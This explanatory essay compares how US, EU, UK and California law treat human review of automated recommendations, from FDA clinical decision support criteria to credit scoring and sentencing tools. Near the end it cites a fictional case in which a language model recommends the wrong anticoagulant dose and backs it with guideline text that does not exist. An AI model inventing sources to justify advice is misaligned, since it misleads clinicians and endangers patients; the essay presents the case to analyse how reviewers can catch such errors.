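- **Purpose and users.** The maker states what the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients.
- **Inputs.** The maker identifies the medical information that the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
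- **Algorithm and validation.** The maker explains in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, for example by machine learning or from an expert panel. It describes the data well enough for a professional to judge whether they represent the professional's own patients. It also reports the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom the software is untested or performs unevenly.
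- **This patient.** The software shows the facts about the patient that bear on the recommendation, and also what it does not know, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The maker can put the first three in the product's labelling, where they are the same for every patient. The last has to appear in the output each time, so a long technical manual is not enough if the screen shows only the recommendation.

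The FDA expects this information even if the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. It warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the most important facts first, with more detail available on request. In some cases the maker may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. It is harder to say whether the reasons a language model writes for its own advice would count as a basis.

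#### Two programs that rank treatments

The FDA describes two similar programs that rank treatments using outcomes in a database of clinical studies. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer, and the other ranks authorized treatments for depression. Both identify the information they take from the patient's record, and neither is for urgent use.

The cancer program meets the fourth criterion. It shows the clinician how its developers selected the studies and identifies the full reports. It also summarizes indicators of each study's strength, such as the number of patients and whether researchers randomly assigned them to treatments. The clinician can see why one drug ranks above another, which studies best match the patient, and what warnings are on the drug label.

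The depression program fails because it does not make the full reports available, identify the studies that best match the patient, or supply the warnings. A psychiatrist could still judge its first choice from general knowledge of the field, but could not find out how large the trial behind that choice was or how similar its participants were to the patient.

The maker must do a lot to meet this standard, but the clinician's part is mostly assumed. In the cancer example, the FDA expects the clinician to have enough time and training to assess the studies, though an oncologist who sees a patient every ten minutes may not open any of them.

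#### Why urgent software fails

The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, however much the maker discloses. This is because it expects automation bias to be stronger when a professional must act at once and has no time to weigh other information. The professional would not have time to read better documentation either.

The argument is plausible, but the FDA cites little evidence for it. At this point in the guidance, it cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The FDA also sets no cutoff in hours for what counts as urgent. It treats predicting a heart attack within 24 hours as urgent, but not estimating the risk of death 90 days after a transplant. It also counts the use of daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care as urgent, though it doesn't specify how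 far ahead the prediction applies.

Urgent software can still reach hospitals under this rule, but as a regulated device. The FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the clinician at the bedside cannot be expected to do so. This division of work is sensible, and it explains much of the fourth criterion, since a product can skip the FDA's review when a professional is in a position to review it instead.

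### What the mammogram software would have to add

The mammogram software described at the start fails only the fourth criterion. It meets the other three because it reads the radiologist's report rather than the image, works from the medical record, and offers a clinician several options. Its use is not urgent. The maker has supplied some of the recommended information, so the gaps are fairly specific.

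| Disclosure | What the maker already provides | What the maker would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | The purpose, intended users, patients and outputs | Nothing |
| Inputs | No adequate account of what the software uses | Each item that it takes from the record and the radiologist's report, with the required data quality |
| Algorithm and validation | The number of training cases and sites, and a summary of performance based on cancers that further imaging and biopsies found | Whether the validation cases were separate from the development cases; how the cases divide by site, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors; results for groups where performance differs |
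| This patient | A list of follow-up options | The main facts behind the options, and any missing or unusual data |

Separate validation cases matter because software can do well on the cases it learned from and much worse on new ones. The breakdown by breast density matters too. If 95,000 of the 100,000 cases came from women whose breasts were not dense, the overall results could look excellent even if the software did badly for the rest. Without the breakdown, a clinician whose patient had dense breasts would have no warning.

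The additions for each patient might take only a few lines. The software could show that it lists an ultrasound because the radiologist recorded dense tissue and the patient's mother had breast cancer. It could also show that it found no genetic test result in the record. A clinician who knows that the patient had such a test last year would see that the list is based on incomplete information.

The FDA bases its conclusion on the three gaps "taken together" and does not say whether closing one or two would be enough. The maker's safest course is to close all three. It could also leave the software unchanged and take it through the process for devices.

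These additions don't change the algorithm, so the software would produce the same lists with the same mistakes, but the FDA would no longer regulate it. That makes sense if clinicians use the new information to catch the mistakes. Otherwise, the maker has escaped regulation by adding text that has no effect on patients.

### How the FDA's reading has changed

The statutory criteria have stayed the same since 2016, but the FDA has changed its interpretation of them several times. It published draft guidance, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, in December 2017 and a revised draft, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in September 2019.

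The 2019 draft proposed a middle category of software that the agency would have authority over but would not actively regulate. It also used an international scheme for rating risk, which separates software that informs a clinician's management of a patient from software that drives it. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022) reports that the draft drew 67 comments. Some commenters asked how to tell a signal from medical information, and others asked how a maker could explain an AI system well enough.

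The final guidance of September 2022 dropped the middle category and the international scheme, and took a strict view of what counts as a recommendation. According to Fulmer and Paulsen, software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or course of treatment, produced a treatment plan for a particular patient, or supported an urgent decision. Without the middle category, the guidance offered no relief to a maker whose software showed a single sound recommendation.

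The FDA's 2022 reading ruled out several outputs, including a treatment plan for a particular patient. The agency relaxed this restriction on 6 January 2026 with the policy on single options. Its new examples include a recommended treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, provided a professional reviews and finalizes it.

The agency also became somewhat more flexible about data. In 2022 it described medical information as the kind that clinicians normally discuss. It now says that information can qualify even if clinicians do not commonly discuss it, as long as accepted sources support its relevance to care. It also clarified that separate measurements, such as routine vital signs at different visits, generally do not form a pattern by themselves.

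Finally, it removed time pressure from the third criterion and left it under the fourth. The reissue of 29 January deleted two leftover references to urgency. The move makes little difference by itself, because software must meet all four criteria and urgent software still fails one of them. It matters more in combination with the policy on single options, which excuses software that fails the third criterion by giving only one recommendation but still requires it to meet the fourth. Faruq and Deoras therefore put the 24-hour heart attack prediction outside the policy, because it fails the fourth criterion. With urgency under that criterion, a maker cannot easily use the new policy to avoid FDA oversight of an emergency tool.

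### Does the test draw the line in the right place?

One objection is that the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute. The statute's third criterion requires only that the software support a professional or provide recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It does not require several options or mention urgency. In ordinary English, "consider an ultrasound" is a recommendation even if it is the only option given.

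The FDA can reply that software that names one treatment comes close to making the choice, and that Congress meant to exclude only software that supports a professional's judgment. This concern is reasonable, but the statute's fourth criterion already seems to address it, since it concerns whether the maker intends the professional to rely primarily on the advice. A single recommendation with a full explanation may be easier to check than a ranked list without one.

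The 2026 version removes most of the practical harm but keeps the disputed interpretation. A program with a single output still fails the third criterion and is legally a device, so its maker depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. In a letter of 13 August, *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association supports the new policy but asks the agency to make it permanent instead of treating it as enforcement discretion. The association argues that Congress wrote the exclusion to deter over-regulation of low-risk software.

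An opposite objection is that the test depends on what the maker intends rather than what clinicians do. Suppose two hospitals buy the same program, with all the recommended disclosures. Clinicians at one open the explanations and reject some of the advice, while those at the other approve every recommendation in five seconds. The program has the same legal status at both hospitals, although at the second it in effect makes the decisions.

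A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to depart from the advice. The fourth criterion deals thoroughly only with information. It treats time and competence as expectations about the intended user, which a maker can meet on paper. It does not cover authority, because that depends on the hospital. For example, a manager's demand for a written justification of every override does not make the software a medical device.

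A test based on intention makes practical sense because a maker controls the design and labelling of its software, but not how many patients a hospital assigns to each clinician. If the software's legal status depended on actual use, it could change from one ward to the next, and the maker would not know before the sale which rules applied.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts that users' reliance and meaningful human oversight matter when the FDA assesses a device's risks and the evidence for it, but argues that they do not by themselves determine the device's legal classification. The Chamber wants the agency to apply the exclusions in section 520(o) before assessing risk. This would give makers more certainty, but software could fall outside the FDA's oversight before anyone asked how people use it.

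The law provides some ways to look at results. The Cures Act requires the FDA to report on the risks and benefits of software that is not a device, and the hospital association wrote its August letter in response to the agency's request for input on that report. The government can also bring software back under regulation if it finds that the software is likely to cause serious harm. Both depend on someone noticing the harm, and a hospital that does not record when clinicians follow wrong advice will have little evidence to give the FDA.

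### Who answers for errors

The fourth criterion also makes it harder to determine who is responsible when advice harms a patient. If software is exempt from regulation because a professional can check it, its maker can argue that the professional should have caught the mistake. This argument becomes stronger the more the maker discloses. Section 520(o)(1)(E) determines only whether the software is a device. Patients' claims for compensation usually fall under state law on malpractice and defective products.

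In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper about generative AI devices. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups, commenting in October, argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these products because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

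These comments were about devices and do not directly address software that escapes regulation, but the argument may be even stronger for such software. A clinician sees one patient at a time and cannot discover that a program misses one cancer in 50 among women with dense breasts. The FDA may have reviewed such figures before a regulated device was sold, whereas the maker of excluded software may be the only one that has them.

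A software maker can reply that it never meets the patient, does not know whether the hospital's records are complete, and cannot stop a clinician from ignoring a clear warning. Holding the maker liable for every bad outcome would also give the clinician less reason to check the advice.

The AMA, which represents physicians, took a position between these two on 29 October (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. This position benefits physicians, but it is reasonable to tie responsibility to control.

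In the mammogram example, responsibility would then depend on where the error arose. If the software performs poorly for women with dense breasts and the maker did not disclose this, the maker should answer for the result. If the hospital's system fails to pass on the patient's family history, the hospital is mainly at fault. If the screen clearly shows that the family history is missing, and the clinician has time to ask the patient but does not, the clinician bears much of the responsibility.

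Real cases will often combine these faults. The maker might disclose the weakness on page 40 of the labelling, the hospital might allow three minutes per patient, and the clinician might approve the list without opening the explanation. The clinician could in theory have reviewed the basis for the advice, but the hospital left too little time and the maker put the most important fact where few people would look. A court or an insurer could work out who was at fault only with a record of the software version, the data it received, what the clinician saw and how long the clinician had. Before signing the contract, a hospital should therefore make sure that the software keeps such a record.

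## When other laws treat a recommendation as a decision

Under the FDA's fourth criterion, software can escape device regulation if a clinician could check its advice. Other laws usually give less weight to whether a person could have checked. Some depend on how strongly an output shapes the result, and others on what the reviewer knows and does. The EU's rules for high-risk AI and for medical software depend mostly on what the system is for, so adding a reviewer does little to exempt it.

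### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

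Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 don't let a company get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" on every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning when it found that Uber's human review of decisions to cut off drivers suspected of fraud was little more than symbolic.

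Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another decides what to do with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions, in effect claiming that its system was advisory.

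The court disagreed. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's computers produced that probability automatically. As for its effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

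The court asked whether SCHUFA's calculation of the score was automated, not whether the bank's handling of the application was. A loan officer at the bank cannot make that calculation less automated, so the officer's judgment matters only if it makes a low score less likely to lead to a refusal.

The court rejected a narrower reading mainly because it would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it lacks the information. The judgment still allows credit scoring, but a score used this way must fall under one of the three exceptions and come with safeguards such as the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

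Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the same score could be a decision when sent to one lender and only information when sent to another. A scoring company therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores. The EDPS similarly advises presuming automation where staff rely heavily on recommendations, but it was describing good practice and disclaims any legal interpretation.

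### What explanation a company owes

In its February 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the same court considered what a company must tell people about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

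The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use either. It may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that the operator would have accepted her with two fewer missed payments.

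An answer like that lets the customer check whether she missed the payments, but not whether missed payments are a good way to predict who will pay a phone bill. The FDA's recommended disclosures should let a clinician judge both the facts about the patient and the evidence behind the method, so the two kinds of explanation are not interchangeable.

The court also limited the use of trade secrecy to withhold information. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A country cannot make a rule that trade secrets always take priority. After this judgment, a company in SCHUFA's position could not refuse to disclose the weights without submitting them for that review.

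### The EU AI Act's focus on purpose

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and helping judges. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on this list. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't cite that oversight to avoid the classification.

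Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would still treat a system as high-risk if the company's terms of service exclude high-risk uses but its marketing promotes them. The guidelines are non-binding, and the CJEU has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

#### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the listed areas if it performs only certain minor tasks that do not materially influence the outcome. The Commission's draft gives examples of what would and would not qualify:

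| Exempt task | Probably qualifies | Probably does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Compares completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
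| A task that prepares for an assessment | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome for the claimant |

In the Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case "plays a decisive role", so it does more than prepare for the assessment. A system that scores or ranks the material probably also goes beyond a narrow procedural task. The FDA is more lenient on this point, because it accepts a ranked list of treatments as support for a clinician.

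The exemption is also hard to apply when a person decides first and AI then checks the decision. The AI can flag an error in the finished work, but if it proposes a materially different answer, the provider can no longer say that the AI merely improves that work. To keep the exemption, a provider might have to make the feedback less specific, even if specific feedback would help the reviewer more.

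A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. Consumer credit scoring is a clear example. Splitting a system into parts that each look minor doesn't help it qualify, because the Commission would assess their combined effect on the decision.

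The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

#### What Articles 14 and 86 require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias and requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, especially when it gives recommendations for human decisions.

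People can be aware of a bias and still not resist it, and Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not specify how much time they need for each case. The Act is more specific about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

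Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

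This right is broader than the GDPR's in that it does not require the decision to be solely automated. A rejected job applicant could use it even if a recruiter carefully considered the AI's recommendation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

#### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act and delays its main rules for high-risk systems. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but sets later dates for the sections that contain Articles 6, 14 and 26.

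| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Applies |
| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | In force on paper since 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and oversight of Annex III systems, such as credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

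The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now have to support its development. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, so its date did not move, but it depends on a class of high-risk systems, and the rules defining that class do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also seems to exempt operators of systems already in use by then, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. For now, someone who has been refused a bank loan is better off relying on the GDPR.

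Article 111 could keep older systems outside the new rules for a long time. A private lender that puts a scoring system into service in November 2027 could keep using the same design after the December deadline without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### European rules for software that informs clinicians

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It moves up to class IIb if the decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, has to approve software in any of these classes.

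The maker of the mammogram software could avoid device regulation in the United States by adding the missing disclosures. But the software would still be a device in class IIa or higher in Europe, no matter how well a clinician could check its list of follow-up options.

According to *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* (Vrijlandt, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), how forcefully software advises also makes no difference to its class. The paper compares three tools for treating infections in children. One, the Feverkidstool, gives a risk score with some advice, while another, NeoPInS, guides doctors more directly on when to stop antibiotics in newborns. Under the FDA's third criterion, a difference like this could determine whether software counts as a device.

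The form of the advice does matter in Europe. NeoPInS is simple enough to print as a flowchart, and a hospital can use the paper version without a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. But an app that leads a doctor through the same steps needs one. The risk to a newborn is much the same, unless the doctor makes more mistakes working through the chart by hand.

An advantage of the European approach is that somebody other than the clinician examines the product. However, Vrijlandt and colleagues warn that certification doesn't confirm a tool's scientific validity, because the regulation doesn't specify what level of evidence the tool needs. This warning may be a little harsh, since Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, list clinical evaluation among the things the regulation governs. Perhaps the greater weakness of the European approach is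 that it gives makers less reason to help clinicians check the advice, since doing so doesn't lower the tool's risk class.

The AI Act should partly make up for this. Medical AI that needs a notified body's approval is high-risk under the Act, so from August 2028 its makers will also have to meet Article 14's human oversight requirements.

### What a reviewer must do in Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also define by regulation what does or does not qualify.

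Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, makes the phrase more concrete. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it alongside other available information. The guidance predates the Act, but the new wording seems to call for much the same behaviour.

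EU law prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Because a UK organisation can often admit that the system decides and offer a proper appeal, it has less reason to employ a token reviewer.

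California's privacy regulator has written the most specific description of the reviewer. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. A business avoids them if a human decision-maker meets three conditions:

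- The person knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The person reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the human's review does not meet the law's requirements, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and explain the decision on request. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it lets them appeal to a qualified person.

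An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. Under that draft, as in the SCHUFA case, heavy reliance on a score could have triggered the rules even if a competent loan officer made the decision. The regulator dropped this wording in 2025, so the final rules protect applicants when loan officers do not do their jobs, but not when careful officers rely heavily on a bad score.

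Of the four things a reviewer needs, California's conditions cover information, competence and authority, but not time. The rules set no minimum review time, although a business that gives a trained employee 20 seconds per application would have trouble showing that the employee had analyzed anything.

### Decisions that only a clinician may make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may assist, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

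The law also requires the software's advice to take account of the individual patient and not rest solely on data about a group. Suppose an insurer's program predicts that patients leave a nursing home 17 days after a hip operation on average, and recommends ending payment on day 17 for a patient who also had a stroke. The program would have to consider the stroke, and a qualified professional would then have to decide whether she still needs care.

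SB 1120 applies even if the software is more accurate than the physicians. This makes sense as a way to keep a professional responsible for refusals, though by the break-even calculation it could also produce more errors. The prohibition covers denials, delays and changes to care but not approvals, which is reasonable because a mistaken refusal can leave the patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money.

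State regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance. The law sets no minimum time for reviewing each case, so a physician with a queue of 200 recommended denials could formally comply while hardly reading them. Because the physician must consider the patient's history, the patient has grounds to object to such a review, but would need some record of how the physician conducted it.

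### A secret risk score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score even though its maker kept the method secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge referred to the score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

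Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the company weighed the factors. The court replied that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a score as one factor, for instance when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

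The court also required written warnings in the report that a judge receives before sentencing. These say that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than a particular person, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. They also say that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

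The warnings caution a judge but provide no way to work out how wrong the score might be for a particular defendant. A judge who learns that a tool may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders still does not know whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. The EU court's approach in Dun & Bradstreet is better on this point because it lets a court examine the secret method itself.

The requirement to give independent reasons is more useful, because a higher court can read them, but the reasons do not show what the judge would have done without the score. The judge in this case said the sentence would have been the same. That may be true, but someone who has seen a "high risk" label cannot easily tell how much it affected how they read the rest of the file.

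### The tests side by side

| Law | What triggers it | What the human must be able to do | What proof the law asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Consider the relevant data and change the decision | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance and explain how it used the person's data |
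| AI Act | A purpose listed in Annex III, or AI in certain regulated products | Understand, interpret, disregard, reverse and stop the system | Technical documentation, or a documented assessment if the provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption |
| Medical Device Regulation, Rule 11 | Software that informs diagnosis or treatment | Nothing that affects the minimum risk class | Approval by a notified body and monitoring after sale |
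| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Weigh the recommendation and depart from it | Evidence that the involvement was meaningful, with no fixed measure |
| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Interpret the output, analyze it with other information, and change the decision | Facts showing that the person met all three conditions |
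| California SB 1120 | Software used to review medical necessity | Decide on the basis of the patient's own history and circumstances | Written policies, periodic performance reviews and access for state inspectors |
| *State v. Loomis* | A COMPAS score at sentencing in Wisconsin | Reach a sentence that other factors independently support | Written warnings and the judge's stated reasons |

None of these tests requires proof that the reviewer makes decisions more accurate. A loan officer who studies every file and wrongly overrides the score would pass most of them more easily than one who correctly accepts it.

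### A lender that follows its score in 97% of cases

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year, along with a score for each applicant from an outside company. Its officers follow the score in 9,700 cases and depart from it in 300. The question in the SCHUFA judgment is how often a low score leads to a refusal. The 97% agreement rate doesn't measure that, although it suggests that the score determines the outcome.

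If 1,000 applicants have low scores and the officers approve 300 of them, only 70% of the low scores lead to refusals, and the lender would have a reasonable argument that its officers' judgment matters. If 4,000 applicants have low scores and the officers again approve 300, the share is 92.5%, which is harder to call because the court gave no threshold. If all 300 departures are instead refusals of people with good scores, the officers refuse every applicant with a low score, and the lender would look much like the banks in the SCHUFA case.

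In the EU, the scoring company would need an Article 22 exception if low scores nearly always lead to refusals, and asking the officers to sign each refusal would not change that. If the lender calculates the score itself, the SCHUFA judgment applies less directly, because one company handles the whole process. The lender would then have to show that its officers consider the whole application and can change the result. From December 2027, a new scoring system would also be high-risk under the AI Act, whether the officers followed it in 97% of cases or 50%.

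In the UK, the lender could admit that the decisions are automated and offer the required safeguards, provided it does not use sensitive data. If it says that people decide, it will need evidence of what the officers do in the 9,700 cases where they agree with the score, such as the documents they open, the time they spend and the reasons they record. As with the Durham police, frequent agreement does not by itself show whether anyone checked.

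In California, the officers' knowledge, analysis and authority would matter more than the 97% figure. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, so the rules would not apply to much of the data in an ordinary consumer loan application. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still entitle a refused applicant to specific reasons for the refusal, whether the decision came from an officer or the score.

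## Showing the basis for a recommendation

Laws that give weight to human review mostly assume that a person with the right information can tell good advice from bad. Some kinds of information that a system can show help a reviewer find errors, but others make the advice more convincing whether or not it is right.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) gives a fictional example of an 82-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The patient weighs 58 kg and has a blood creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. A language model connected to the hospital's records recommends 5 mg of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, twice a day. The label calls for only 2.5 mg if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less,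 and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

This patient meets all three. The model has read the record correctly, but its explanation states that the patient does not qualify for the lower dose and cites guideline text that does not exist. The physician is in a hurry, finds the explanation convincing and approves the dose. The patient then bleeds severely and needs intensive care.

### What a system can show, and what checking it costs

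A system can show at least eight things to support its advice. The times in this table are rough because they depend on the screen design and the reviewer's experience.

| What the system shows | Error it can reveal | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used and missing | An outdated weight, another patient's test result, a missing test | Seconds for someone who knows the patient, minutes in the record otherwise |
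| Matched guideline criteria | A rule applied wrongly | Seconds per criterion, plus enough training to judge whether the rule fits the patient |
| Sources | A claim that its source does not support | Seconds for a quoted passage, many minutes for a whole paper |
| Influential features | Reliance on something irrelevant | Seconds to look, plus training in what the display means |
| Similar past cases | A patient who differs from those the advice suits | Minutes, and the skill to tell which differences matter |
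| Stated confidence | No particular error, but it can point to doubtful cases | Seconds to read, but test data to know whether to believe it |
| A written rationale | A contradiction, a false fact or a bad inference | A minute to read, and more for each claim |
| Validation results | A tool that performs badly for this kind of patient | Hours and some statistics, but only once per version |

The inputs are usually the easiest thing to check, and checking them can reveal mistakes that nobody would find by studying the reasoning. If the software used a patient's weight from two years ago, the dose may be wrong even though the calculation is correct. The screen should also show which inputs are missing, because few people notice unprompted that a test is absent. Checking the inputs would not have caught the error in Xu's example, where the model had the right inputs and still got the dose wrong.

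A clinician who saw the matched criteria would have caught that error. The screen puts the patient's 58 kg next to the label's limit of 60 kg, so the clinician only has to compare two numbers. Judging whether the rule suits the patient takes more skill, for example when a temporary illness has raised the creatinine level.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A link often helps answer only the first. A quoted passage makes the second easy to check, while the third may require looking up how old a guideline is and which patients it covers. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians said they checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or by asking the model more questions. Some also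 checked the model's references, which gave them a sense of security.

Software that does not follow explicit rules often highlights the features that most affected its output, such as an area of an X-ray or a few words in a review. The highlighting can expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung diagnosis based on something outside the lungs. But even when the highlighted area is inside the lungs, the software may have misread it.

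Past cases have a similar weakness. Clinicians are used to reasoning from earlier patients, but the software chooses which patients count as similar. If it matches patients by age but not by kidney function, the comparison could make the wrong dose of apixaban look safe.

A stated confidence of 90% is meaningful only if about 90% of the answers with that rating are right, which nobody can check from a single case. Validation results also describe many cases. *From Algorithm to Bedside* suggests asking whether researchers studied patients like one's own, what they compared the tool with, and what happens when it is wrong. A hospital committee can answer these questions once for everyone. But even if a tool was 95% accurate in a good study, the clinician can't tell from that result whether it is right about today's patient.

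### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. Suppose the software's answer is that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the software draws its path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a path.

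A small change in the question can make the same explanation nearly useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to the recommended exit shows that a person can get there, but not that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. Likewise, a good argument for one drug does not show that it is better than the alternatives.

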